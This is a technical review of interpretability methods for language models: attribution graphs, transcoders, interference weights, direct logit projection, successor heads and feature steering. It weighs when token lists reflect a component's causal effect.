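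The "Analytics" features are active at the word "Analytics", several tokens before the prediction, so their direct effect on the "DAG" logit is zero whatever their token lists contain. They have edges to the logit through attention heads, but they contribute mostly through "say _A", "say DA_" and "say DAG" features in layer 13 and later. A list of words related to analytics might describe the text that activates these features, but it would not show that they supply an "A" here.

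The researchers tested the links in the original model by reversing the sign of each group's activations. Suppressing the features for a word weakened the features for its initial. Suppressing either "Digital" or "Analytics" weakened the "say DA_" features. Reversing "say _A", a single feature, had only a minor effect on the logit, but multiplying its activation by −5 had a clear effect.

They also tested whether the "Analytics" features depend on layers 13 and beyond. Their method, constrained patching, calculates the altered MLP outputs for a range of layers once and holds them fixed, so only MLPs after the range can respond. The "say" features can react to the change if the range ends before layer 13, but not if it includes their layers. The graph therefore implies that the effect on the logit should level off before layer 13 and then shrink toward the last layer.

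To check this, Ameisen and colleagues steered each "Analytics" feature negatively over a range of layers that started at layer 1 and ended at successively later layers. They attribute the decrease in steering's effect to the layers held fixed. Once the range includes every layer, only the feature's direct edge to the logit can still contribute. The test used a large steering factor and kept the attention patterns frozen, so it is better evidence for the order of the steps than for the size of each contribution.

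### Interference weights

Building a graph for every prompt is laborious, and it would be simpler to read the connections between features from the weights. The part of an edge that travels along the residual connection has the same weight on every prompt. Ameisen and colleagues call it a virtual weight:

$$V_{st} = r_t \cdot \sum_{\ell_s \le k < \ell_t} d_{s,k}$$

Millions of features share a residual stream with far fewer dimensions, so almost every pair has some virtual weight between them, including pairs that are never active together. These interference weights have no useful function, but they can be large. For a feature that promotes names of games, many of the largest virtual weights led to features with no clear relation to games.

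Ameisen and colleagues filter the weights by how often and how strongly two features are active together. Their preferred version is called target-weighted expected residual attribution (TWERA):

$$V_{st}^{\text{TWERA}} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[a_s a_t]}{\mathbb{E}[a_t]}\, V_{st}$$

For the game feature, TWERA kept a connection with "Ultimate frisbee" and removed many unrelated ones. But the result depends heavily on the activations. A weight of 10 between features that are never active together becomes 0, as intended, while a weight of 0.1 becomes 2 if the fraction is 20, so a very weak connection between two frequently active features can rank among the strongest. TWERA also handles inhibition poorly. If one feature reliably switches another off, the two are rarely active together, so TWERA discards an important connection.

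A feature's token list is also a set of virtual weights, with the unembedding rows as the targets. In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) argue that these weights should contain interference too. A token can therefore rank high on the list even if the model never gives it meaningful probability in the texts where the feature is active. They write that avoiding this interference was their main motivation for studying attribution graphs.

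Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, found such a case in a trained one-layer transformer. The model can complete "ACETYLCHOLIN" with "E". The largest weight on the direct path from the last token, "IN", points to "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. This weight can only make predictions worse, but it does little harm because other paths outweigh it. When the researchers ranked the weights by estimated effect on the output rather than by size, "utions" fell down the list and "E" rose to second place.

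The features of the model's only MLP gave mixed results. One responds mainly to the ends of words in European languages, especially French, but its largest weights are on Arabic-script tokens. Another responds to Chinese text, and its largest weights are on sensible tokens and improve the model's predictions. No layer follows this MLP to erase or rewrite its output, so interference can make a token list misleading even without those effects. A co-activation correction might remove implausible tokens from an early feature's list, but it would not show how later layers respond to the feature.

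### What the graphs leave out

In the acronym graph, the word "National" has almost no influence on the answer. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it mainly affects where attention heads attend. The graph takes attention patterns as given, so it omits this effect. Sometimes the omitted part is the interesting part of the explanation. For the prompt "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", the graph traces the answer "Sally" to the earlier "Sally" but doesn't show why the heads attended there. The early heads in the sentences about Mary and John would also be hard to find in such a graph, since they act mainly by changing where the name movers attend.

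A path also can't be traced back past an error node, because error nodes have no incoming edges. When Claude 3.5 Haiku refused a scrambled-letter request for malware, almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, and the researchers could not trace the origin of the refusal.

Without error terms or frozen attention, the replacement model matched the 18-layer model's top token on only about half of the test prompts. The test was fairly demanding because the researchers chose prompts that the original model completed correctly with less than 80% confidence. The local version matches the original model exactly only on the prompt used to build it. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) explains that the error terms are specific to that input.

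Attribution graphs also normally show only active features. In the toy model where a later layer compensates for an ablated early component, a graph made before the ablation would therefore omit that layer and would not show why removing the early component has so little effect.

### Testing a graph in the original model

*Circuit Tracing* and later work treat a graph as a hypothesis. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) argues that a graph directly explains the substitute model, and explains the original only if the substitute is faithful to it. Olah (2025) compares the problem to sorting algorithms, which can reach the same result by different steps. To check whether the two models use the same steps, researchers have to change a feature in the original and compare the effect with the one the graph predicts.

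Ameisen and colleagues did this for every feature on 20 prompts. Of three measures, a feature's total influence best predicted the effect of ablating it on the model's output, followed by its direct edge to the logits and then its activation. For pairs of features, the influence of one on the other had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of ablation.

Part of this agreement comes from the design of the test. When attention patterns are frozen in the original model too, an intervention will almost always confirm a single edge, so testing longer chains is more informative. The replacement model is also least accurate on these chains. The researchers compared the effects of matching changes in the local replacement model and the original. One layer later, the two models' responses had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the discrepancies grew considerably over the following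 layers. The graph is therefore a less certain guide to how early features affect the output, because they have more layers ahead of them.

CLTs can also hide intermediate steps. In the two-token example, a CLT feature for the early component could write $(1, 0)$ in its own layer and $(-0.9, 2)$ in the next. The later block would then need no feature of its own, and the training objective encourages having fewer active features. The sum of the decoder vectors would give a correct token list, with +0.1 for A and +2 for B. But the graph would show the early feature promoting B directly, whereas in the original model the later block does so. For the same reason, a CLT feature's token list isn't equivalent to that of an SAE feature, which has only one decoder vector.

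*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* demonstrates this problem in a toy model with known circuits. The CLTs could rewrite multi-step computations as sums of one-step computations that produced the same behavior. Something similar may happen in language models. Ameisen and colleagues also built a graph for the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:" from per-layer transcoders, whose features write only to their own layer. That graph contained a path of length 7 made up entirely of "Copenhagen" features, all of which the CLT merged into features in layer 1. Merging them makes the graph easier to read but could hide real interactions between the "Copenhagen" and "Denmark" features along the way.

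### Explaining where heads attend

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, extended the graphs to explain attention patterns. If each residual state is a sum of features, a head's attention score $x_i^\top W_{QK}\, x_j$ is a sum over pairs of features, plus bias and error terms:

$$s_{ij} \approx \sum_{p,\,q} a_p\, a_q\; d_p^\top W_{QK}\, d_q$$

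Here $p$ runs over the features active at position $i$, and $q$ over those at position $j$. The researchers also calculate how much each head contributed to each edge in the graph.

In the "Aunt Sally" example, the relevant heads attend to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. Reducing the "name of aunt/uncle" features at "Sally" only in the calculation of these heads' attention scores made Claude 3.5 Haiku predict generic names for aunts instead of repeating "Sally". Projecting these features onto the vocabulary could not have revealed this effect, because the intervention changed only where the heads attended.

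The researchers had to intervene on roughly 3% to 10% of all heads. When they froze the attention patterns of the others, fewer than half as many were enough, probably because later heads would otherwise compensate. Because their method uses SAEs on the residual stream instead of CLTs, attributions through the MLPs are no longer linear and may apply only to the prompt in question. The method also explains attention scores more easily than the final attention weights, each of which depends on the scores at all positions.

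*Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) also divides attention scores among interpretable features and calculates how much of each score those features leave unexplained.

### Open-source graphs

Hanna and colleagues' library made the method available for open models with up to 14 billion parameters. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, from five organizations including Anthropic and Google DeepMind, write that such replications have reproduced many of the original findings. For "The state containing Dallas has its capital in", a graph of Gemma-2 2B showed one path from "Dallas" through "Texas" to "Austin" and others directly from "Dallas" to "Austin". An early feature can thus contribute to an answer through several paths.

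The joint report also describes failures. Error nodes often block the important paths. There is evidence that models represent numbers along a helix when they add, but the graphs show separate features for different combinations of digits. A transcoder can therefore reproduce an MLP's outputs without preserving the structure of its representations.

Common quality scores don't detect this kind of failure. *CLT-Forge* (2026) reports a replacement score of about 0.8 for GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B, which means about 80% of the influence traced back from the output starts at the input tokens and the rest at error nodes. The score doesn't show whether the original model uses the same steps as the graph. *DifFRACT* (2026) replaced all 32 MLPs it studied in an image generator with transcoders and got qualitatively the same images. It presents this as sufficient for circuit analysis, but similar images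 are weak evidence that the two models produce them in the same way.

### How much of a prediction early layers can reconstruct

Attribution graphs explain individual prompts. *Tracing Computation Density in LLMs* (Kervadec, Lysova and colleagues, 2026) measures more generally how much of a network its predictions require, using ten models with 7 to 14 billion parameters and thousands of short Wikipedia passages. The edges in its graphs are residual connections, MLP outputs and the vectors that each head moves between tokens; the graphs contain no learned features. For a 100-token input, a model with 32 layers and 32 heads has about 5 million edges.

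The researchers worked backward from the final state at the last token, keeping the edges that carried the largest vectors relative to the others entering the same node. They then set all other edges to zero and compared the output with the original.

About 0.1% of the edges were enough to recover the head of the output distribution, including the most likely token. In Qwen3-14B, about 80% of these edges were in the early and early-middle layers. With 1% of the edges, the researchers recovered 40% to 60% of the total probability. The edges added after that came mostly from later layers and gradually refined the rest of the distribution.

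The result suggests that early components contribute a great deal to the top prediction, as the large total effects of early layers in the Chinchilla model also did. It doesn't show that they contribute along the direct path, because early outputs can act through the later components that remain in the small subgraph. Some early components may also do general processing that nearly every prediction needs, like the first MLP in GPT-2 Small, rather than carry information specific to the prompt. The subgraphs overlapped substantially between texts, and smaller ones tended to be enough when the predicted word was common.

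Kervadec and colleagues also selected edges by the size of their vectors, which doesn't measure causal importance. A large early output could be included even if later heads erase most of it. They tested each subgraph as a whole by setting the remaining edges to zero, so the experiment shows what the selected edges can reconstruct together but not what each one does. Still, an unreadable token list is a poor reason to dismiss an early component, since the model's top prediction may depend on that component.

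## When a direct projection can be trusted

Apart from normalization, a token list exactly describes the effect of anything the last MLP writes. The list usually becomes less reliable the more layers follow a component. But a head in the middle of a network can act mostly along the direct path, so its list can be accurate, and in some models even a direction one layer from the output may give a poor list.

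### Exactness in the last layer

No block follows the last MLP, so no later block can respond to a change in its output $c$, and the direct effect of $c$ is its total effect. If we remove $c$ from the final state $h_L$ and hold the normalization scale at its original value, every logit changes by exactly the score that direct projection gives. To include the change in scale, we can subtract $c$ from a saved copy of $h_L$, normalize the result and apply $W_U$. This gives the true change in the logits without another run of the model. It would also capture the effect of the confidence neurons in GPT-2 Medium, which act by changing the scale.

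The architecture determines which other components qualify. In GPT-2, the last MLP reads the output of the last layer's attention heads, so it can still change their effect on the logits. The Pythia models compute attention and the MLP in parallel from the same input, so no MLP reads the output of the last layer's heads. Gemma-2 models apply a soft cap after the unembedding, which compresses large logits. The cap keeps the tokens in the same order, but a contribution to an already high logit changes the final logit by less than its projected score. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) measures the effects of Gemma-2 features before this cap, where the readout is linear.

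### Why the error shrinks as fewer layers remain

Suppose that no later block ever changes its output by more than a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the change in its input. A component's output $c$ then changes the stream by at most $(1+\varepsilon)\lVert c \rVert$ after one block, $(1+\varepsilon)^2\lVert c \rVert$ after two, and so on. With $n$ blocks remaining, the part of the final change that direct projection leaves out has a limited length:

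$$\lVert \Delta h_L - c \rVert \le \left((1+\varepsilon)^n - 1\right)\lVert c \rVert$$

If $\varepsilon$ is 0.05, the limit is 10% of the length of $c$ when two blocks remain and 63% when ten remain. For an MLP in layer 3 of a 40-layer model, which has 74 blocks after it, the limit is 3,600%. These are worst cases, since the responses of different blocks can point in different directions and partly cancel. But the limit gives a useful guarantee only near the output.

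The limit also applies to the whole vector, not to individual tokens. A response much shorter than $c$ can still change the rank of a token that $c$ barely promotes, so the top of a list is usually more reliable than the middle.

Measurements mostly fit this picture. For the very last layers of the Chinchilla model, only the direct effect was substantial. Arad and colleagues could steer toward listed tokens mainly with late features. The logit lens and J-lens agree closely near the output, where Ostrow and colleagues note that the derivative of the final state is closer to the identity matrix. However, $\varepsilon$ differs between blocks, and a late block can respond strongly. For example, the last MLP in Pythia-160M sometimes made up for much of what a head just before it had contributed.

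### Successor heads

Gould, Ong and colleagues (2023), in *Successor Heads*, describe attention heads that turn an item in a sequence into the next one, such as "Monday" into "Tuesday". They found these heads by projection. For each token $t$, they took the first MLP's output on its embedding $e_t$, applied the head's fixed linear map $W_{OV}$, and then applied the unembedding:

$$W_U\, W_{OV}\, \mathrm{MLP}_0(e_t)$$

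A head passes the test on "Monday" if "Tuesday" scores higher than every other day. It counts as a successor head if it passes on more than half of the items in eight kinds of sequence, including numbers, months and letters. Such heads exist in models with 31 million to 12 billion parameters. The best one in Pythia-1.4B, head 0 in layer 12 (L12H0), scores eight times as high as the second-best.

Pythia-1.4B has 24 layers, so eleven layers could still change what L12H0 writes. To find out how much they matter, the researchers ran the model on 128 passages of ordinary text and removed the head's direct effect, its indirect effect, or both. They looked at the prompts where prediction error rose and calculated how much of the increase came from each kind of prompt. With resample ablation, the shares were:

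| Effect removed | Next item in a sequence | Acronym | Some later item | Copied word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 33% | 11% | 10% | 11% |
| Indirect | 5.8% | 2.7% | 11% | 8% |
| Total | 30% | 6.5% | 11% | 6.2% |

Of the extra error caused by removing the direct effect, 33% came from prompts whose correct continuation was the next item in a sequence. This does not mean that a third of the head's effect is direct. Each percentage is a share of its own row's total, so the percentages do not show which effect is larger. If removing the indirect effect caused ten times as much extra error overall, its 5.8% would be more error on sequences than the direct effect's 33%.

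The total makes this unlikely. If the two kinds of extra error added up, each total share would be a weighted average of the two shares above it. The direct effect would need a weight of about 89% to get 30% from 33% and 5.8%. With mean ablation, where the three shares are 38.2%, 6.5% and 27%, it would need about 65%. These weights are only a rough guide because prediction error doesn't add up this way, and in the last column the total is lower than both parts. Direct effects therefore probably dominate when L12H0 continues a sequence, but the study does not establish their exact share. Gould and colleagues conclude only that the head's downstream effects are not very important for this task.

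A second test supports the head's role. On each of 64 prompts that required the next number or letter in a list, L12H0 raised the correct token along the direct path more than any other head did. But the researchers had used projection to choose the head, so its accurate projection is weak evidence of how common such heads are.

The study also shows how to project an early direction when we know which component reads it. Just after the first MLP, the tuned lens predicted "morning" for "Sunday", and its top prediction was the next item in the sequence less than 1% of the time. A list of top tokens from that depth would miss "Monday". But when the researchers applied the map of head L12H0 to SAE features of the first MLP's output before the unembedding, a feature active on "2", "32" and other numbers ending in 2 promoted numbers ending in 3, as expected. These features worked less well for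 days and letters, so they capture only part of what the head reads.

### Measuring the direct share of any component

The same method can show whether a particular token list deserves trust. It needs a prompt, a pair of tokens to compare, and a replacement $r$ for the component's output $c$:

1. Run the model on the prompt and save $c$ and the final state.
2. Exchange $c$ for $r$ in the saved final state and recalculate the margin between the two tokens. The change is the direct effect, $D$.
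3. Run the model again with $r$ in place of $c$, letting all later layers respond. The change in the margin is the total effect, $T$.

With a frozen normalization scale, the indirect effect is $I = T - D$. Gould and colleagues measure it separately, by running the model with $r$ and then putting $c$ back into the final state. A useful summary is

$$\text{direct share} = \frac{|D|}{|D| + |I|}$$

For the layer-3 head with a direct effect of 0.3 logits and an indirect effect of 1.7, the direct share is 15%. The simpler ratio $D/T$ gives the same answer here but fails when the two effects have opposite signs. If a head directly contributes 1 logit and later layers restore 0.7 after its removal, $D/T$ is 333%, while the direct share is 59%.

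It is best to calculate the share for each prompt before averaging, because indirect effects of opposite sign would otherwise cancel. For a component at an early token, a researcher also needs to measure the effect at later positions, where the component's direct effect is zero. To check the whole list rather than just one pair, the researcher can compare the list's top twenty tokens with the twenty tokens whose logits fall most when the component is removed.

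All this takes at least one extra run for every prompt and replacement, whereas a projection requires no text and can cover a whole dictionary of features with one matrix multiplication. Researchers therefore have good reason to project first, provided they then measure the causal effects of the features on which a conclusion depends.

### Differences between model families

Results from one model family may not carry over to another. The logit lens gives sensible intermediate predictions on GPT-2, but Belrose and colleagues found in 2023 that it does much worse on GPT-Neo, BLOOM and OPT. Size doesn't explain the difference, since GPT-2 Small, OPT-125M and the smallest GPT-Neo all have 12 layers and about 125 million parameters.

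In the smallest GPT-Neo, one likely cause is a large vector that all token embeddings have in common. The embeddings have an average length of 11.4, and their mean has a length of 11. Write the embedding of token $t$ as $m + r_t$, where $m$ is the mean and $r_t$ is what distinguishes the token. GPT-Neo uses the same matrix for the unembedding, so if we leave out normalization, the score of token $s$ is

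$$(m + r_s)\cdot(m + r_t) = (m \cdot m + m \cdot r_t) + m \cdot r_s + r_s \cdot r_t$$

The terms in parentheses are the same for every $s$, so they don't affect the ranking. The next term, $m \cdot r_s$, raises the scores of certain tokens whatever the input, and only the last term depends on both $s$ and $t$. Since a typical $r_t$ has a length of about 3, the last term is at most about 9, while $m \cdot r_s$ can reach 33. The same few tokens can therefore top the list for every input.

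This problem affects the logit lens more than the projection of a single direction. A neuron's output weights need not contain $m$, and an SAE can represent $m$ with its constant vector instead of its features. A poor logit lens therefore does not prove that a model's components have misleading token lists. But GPT-Neo's logit lens also becomes sensible if we run the last block before applying the unembedding. Apparently the last block changes the coordinates of what earlier layers wrote, which would affect single directions too. The fault looks different in BLOOM and OPT-125M, where the logit lens tends to return the current input token.

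The evidence for current open models comes from the tests of Gemma-3-4b, Qwen3.5-4B and Llama-3.1 8B described earlier. Direct projection gave useful information about all three, but the tests used different tasks and depths, so their results cannot be used to rank the model families. Measuring the direct share in the model being studied is safer than relying on a result from GPT-2.

### Directions whose effect depends on the text

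A single token list can describe a direction's direct effect, because that effect follows $W_U d$ on every prompt, apart from normalization. But the later layers can respond to the direction differently on each prompt, and then no single list describes its total effect.

Ostrow and colleagues measure this variation with three quantities. Let $K$ be the derivative of the final state, $\tau$ tokens later, with respect to the state at an earlier layer in text $x$. For a direction $v$ of length 1, they define

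$$a = \mathbb{E}_{x,\tau}\lVert Kv\rVert, \qquad \rho_\tau = \frac{\mathbb{E}_x \lVert \mathbb{E}_\tau Kv\rVert}{a}, \qquad \rho_x = \frac{\lVert \mathbb{E}_{x,\tau} Kv\rVert}{\mathbb{E}_x \lVert \mathbb{E}_\tau Kv\rVert}$$

The magnitude $a$ is the average size of the response. Lag coherence $\rho_\tau$ is 1 if the response points the same way at all later positions, and context coherence $\rho_x$ is 1 if it points the same way in all texts. The product of the three is the length of the average response, which a J-lens preserves.

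Suppose adding $v$ in one text changes the final state by $(3, 0)$ at the next token and $(1, 0)$ at the one after. In a second text, the changes are $(0, 3)$ and $(0, 1)$. The magnitude is 2 and the lag coherence is 1, but the context coherence is only 0.71. The average response is $(1, 1)$, which promotes two tokens equally, although adding $v$ promotes only one of them in each text.

Averaging can distort a whole matrix in the same way. One matrix might multiply the first of two numbers by 4 and set the second to zero, while another does the reverse. Each responds to only one direction, but their average multiplies both numbers by 2 and so treats all directions alike. Ostrow and colleagues give a larger example in which every matrix has a few strong directions but the average has none.

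They also measured the three quantities in four open models with up to 14 billion parameters, from the middle layer to the last. The main directions of the J-lens were more coherent than random ones in every model. Coherence fell fastest from one direction to the next in Qwen3-14B, the largest of the four, which may mean larger models have fewer directions with a consistent effect.

These measurements start at the next token, so they leave out the residual connection, which carries $v$ to the output unchanged in every text. If the later layers' responses average to zero, as they did for token B when a block raised it in half of all contexts and lowered it in the rest, the average total effect is exactly what the projection shows. The projected list of tokens would then be a fair summary of what the direction does in general, even if it is wrong about every single text. The early layers of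 Claude Sonnet 4.5 probably don't work this way. If the indirect effects canceled out there, the J-lens vectors would point the same way as the unembedding rows, but the two are nearly orthogonal.

### Removing the same feature from different texts

Hoang and colleagues tested consistency in Gemma-2 2B. They removed one SAE feature at a time from the stream after layer 12, on up to 64 texts where it was active, and recorded how all the logits changed. Removing a feature always subtracts the same decoder vector, scaled by the activation, so any variation in the direction of the effect must come from the later layers, apart from variation caused by normalization.

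One group of features helps the model recall which country a city is in. The researchers had enough data to classify these features in three kinds of SAE:

| Kind of SAE | Features with enough data | One consistent direction | Other low-dimensional pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 7,715 | 5 | 14.0% |
| TopK | 1,167 | 14 | 36.3% |
| Matryoshka Batch TopK | 1,750 | 6 | 30.3% |

Only 25 of the 10,632 features changed the logits in nearly the same direction each time. A second group was active in tasks where the prompt itself determines the answer, such as copying a random word. In this group, 3 of 239 cases had one consistent direction. This is expected, because a feature that helps the model copy has to promote "apple" in one prompt and "car" in another.

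These features still affect the model's output. In one task, the prompt assigns labels to groups of words and the model has to produce the right label. No fixed token list could describe what nine of the TopK features do, but removing them lowered accuracy from 100% to 18.4%. Removing nine similarly active features left accuracy at 93.6% on average.

The test underrates features that reliably affect only a few tokens, because it compares changes across the entire vocabulary. Suppose that removing a feature always lowers "France" by 2 logits and shifts each of 256,000 other logits by 0.02, up or down at random. Two such changes have a cosine similarity of only about 0.04, yet a list with "France" at the top would be right every time. The study also covers only one layer, and 13 more follow it, so the figures should not be applied to late features.

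### Changing a direction's strength

Direct projection is linear. Doubling a direction's strength doubles every score, and reversing its sign turns the list upside down. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, found total effects that do not behave like this. They studied a feature in layer 20 of Qwen3-1.7B that, judging by the texts that activate it, stands for disclaimers such as "I don't have personal feelings". They steered it at five strengths while asking the model about itself:

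| Strength | −1000 | −500 | 0 | +500 | +1000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers with a disclaimer | 3.1% | 72.9% | 87.5% | 34.4% | 0% |

Stronger steering removed the disclaimers, so the label does not describe the feature's effect at every strength. At +500, the model instead wrote about being deep in contemplation. Most of these answers were repetitive, and only 12 of 96 met the researchers' standard for intact text. A Gemma-2 feature gave a cleaner result, with nearly nine in ten answers intact at a strength of −200. Disclaimers fell from 97.2% to 61.1%, and the share of answers in which the model called itself "we" rose from 5.6% to 100%.

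Because the projection is linear, the scores of several directions also add up, but their total effects may not. Suppressing any one of three nearly orthogonal Qwen features at −500 left recipes and repair instructions intact. Suppressing all three together filled 7 of 72 answers with meaningless codes. Random directions that changed the length and angle of the stream by about the same amount did this in 6 of 2,400 answers, so the size of the change cannot explain the difference.

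The steering was strong, since the residual stream in this layer of Qwen has an average length of about 1,577 on the prompts. Ordinary activations may stay within a range where the response is closer to linear. A search through 50 Qwen features also found no other coherent switch like the one from disclaimers to contemplation. The labels came from activating texts rather than token lists, but a token list has the same limitation because it doesn't change with steering strength.

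### What the size of a projection can predict

A projection can be informative even if its top tokens are not. *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (Duan, 2026) tests whether simple statistics of an SAE feature predict what steering with it will disturb. One of these statistics is the direct-logit footprint, the length of the vector $W_U d$, which measures how strongly the feature acts on the vocabulary as a whole, regardless of which tokens rank highest.

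For 300 features in each of four models, Duan added each feature's decoder vector to the residual stream at the last token and counted how many features in a later layer changed noticeably. The footprint had a rank correlation of 0.46 with this count in Llama-3.1 8B and 0.39 in Pythia-70M. In Llama, part of the correlation may reflect the length of the decoder vectors, since longer ones have larger footprints and change the stream more. The Pythia vectors all have the same length, so the correlation there must have another source.

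The result does not hold in every model. Predictions based only on the footprint and related statistics correlated with the count at 0.59 in Pythia-70M, 0.06 in GPT-2 Small and −0.04 in Gemma-2 2B. In GPT-2, the best single predictor was how close a feature's decoder vector is to those of other features.

Duan also measured how consistently each feature changed the logits across texts, using the average cosine similarity between a feature's individual effects and their mean, with the sign ignored. The ranges below cover the features predicted to steer most and least cleanly:

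| Model | Layers after the steered one | Consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 1 | 0.80–0.88 |
| GPT-2 Small | 4 | 0.54–0.61 |
| Gemma-2 2B | 13 | 0.17–0.21 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 15 | 0.21–0.22 |

Effects were far more consistent where few layers remained, as the depth argument predicts. But the models also differ in size, training and SAEs, so the table cannot isolate the effect of depth. Steering strength relative to the stream differed too, because each feature's decoder vector was added once, without adjusting for the stream's length. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen measured an average stream length of 772 in layer 20 of the instruction-tuned Gemma-2 2B, compared with 35 in layer 19 of the instruction-tuned Llama-3.1 8B. A vector of length 1 is tiny next to 772, so rounding errors may account for some of Gemma's low consistency. Steering one model at several depths, and scaling the strength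 to the stream at each depth, would separate these explanations.
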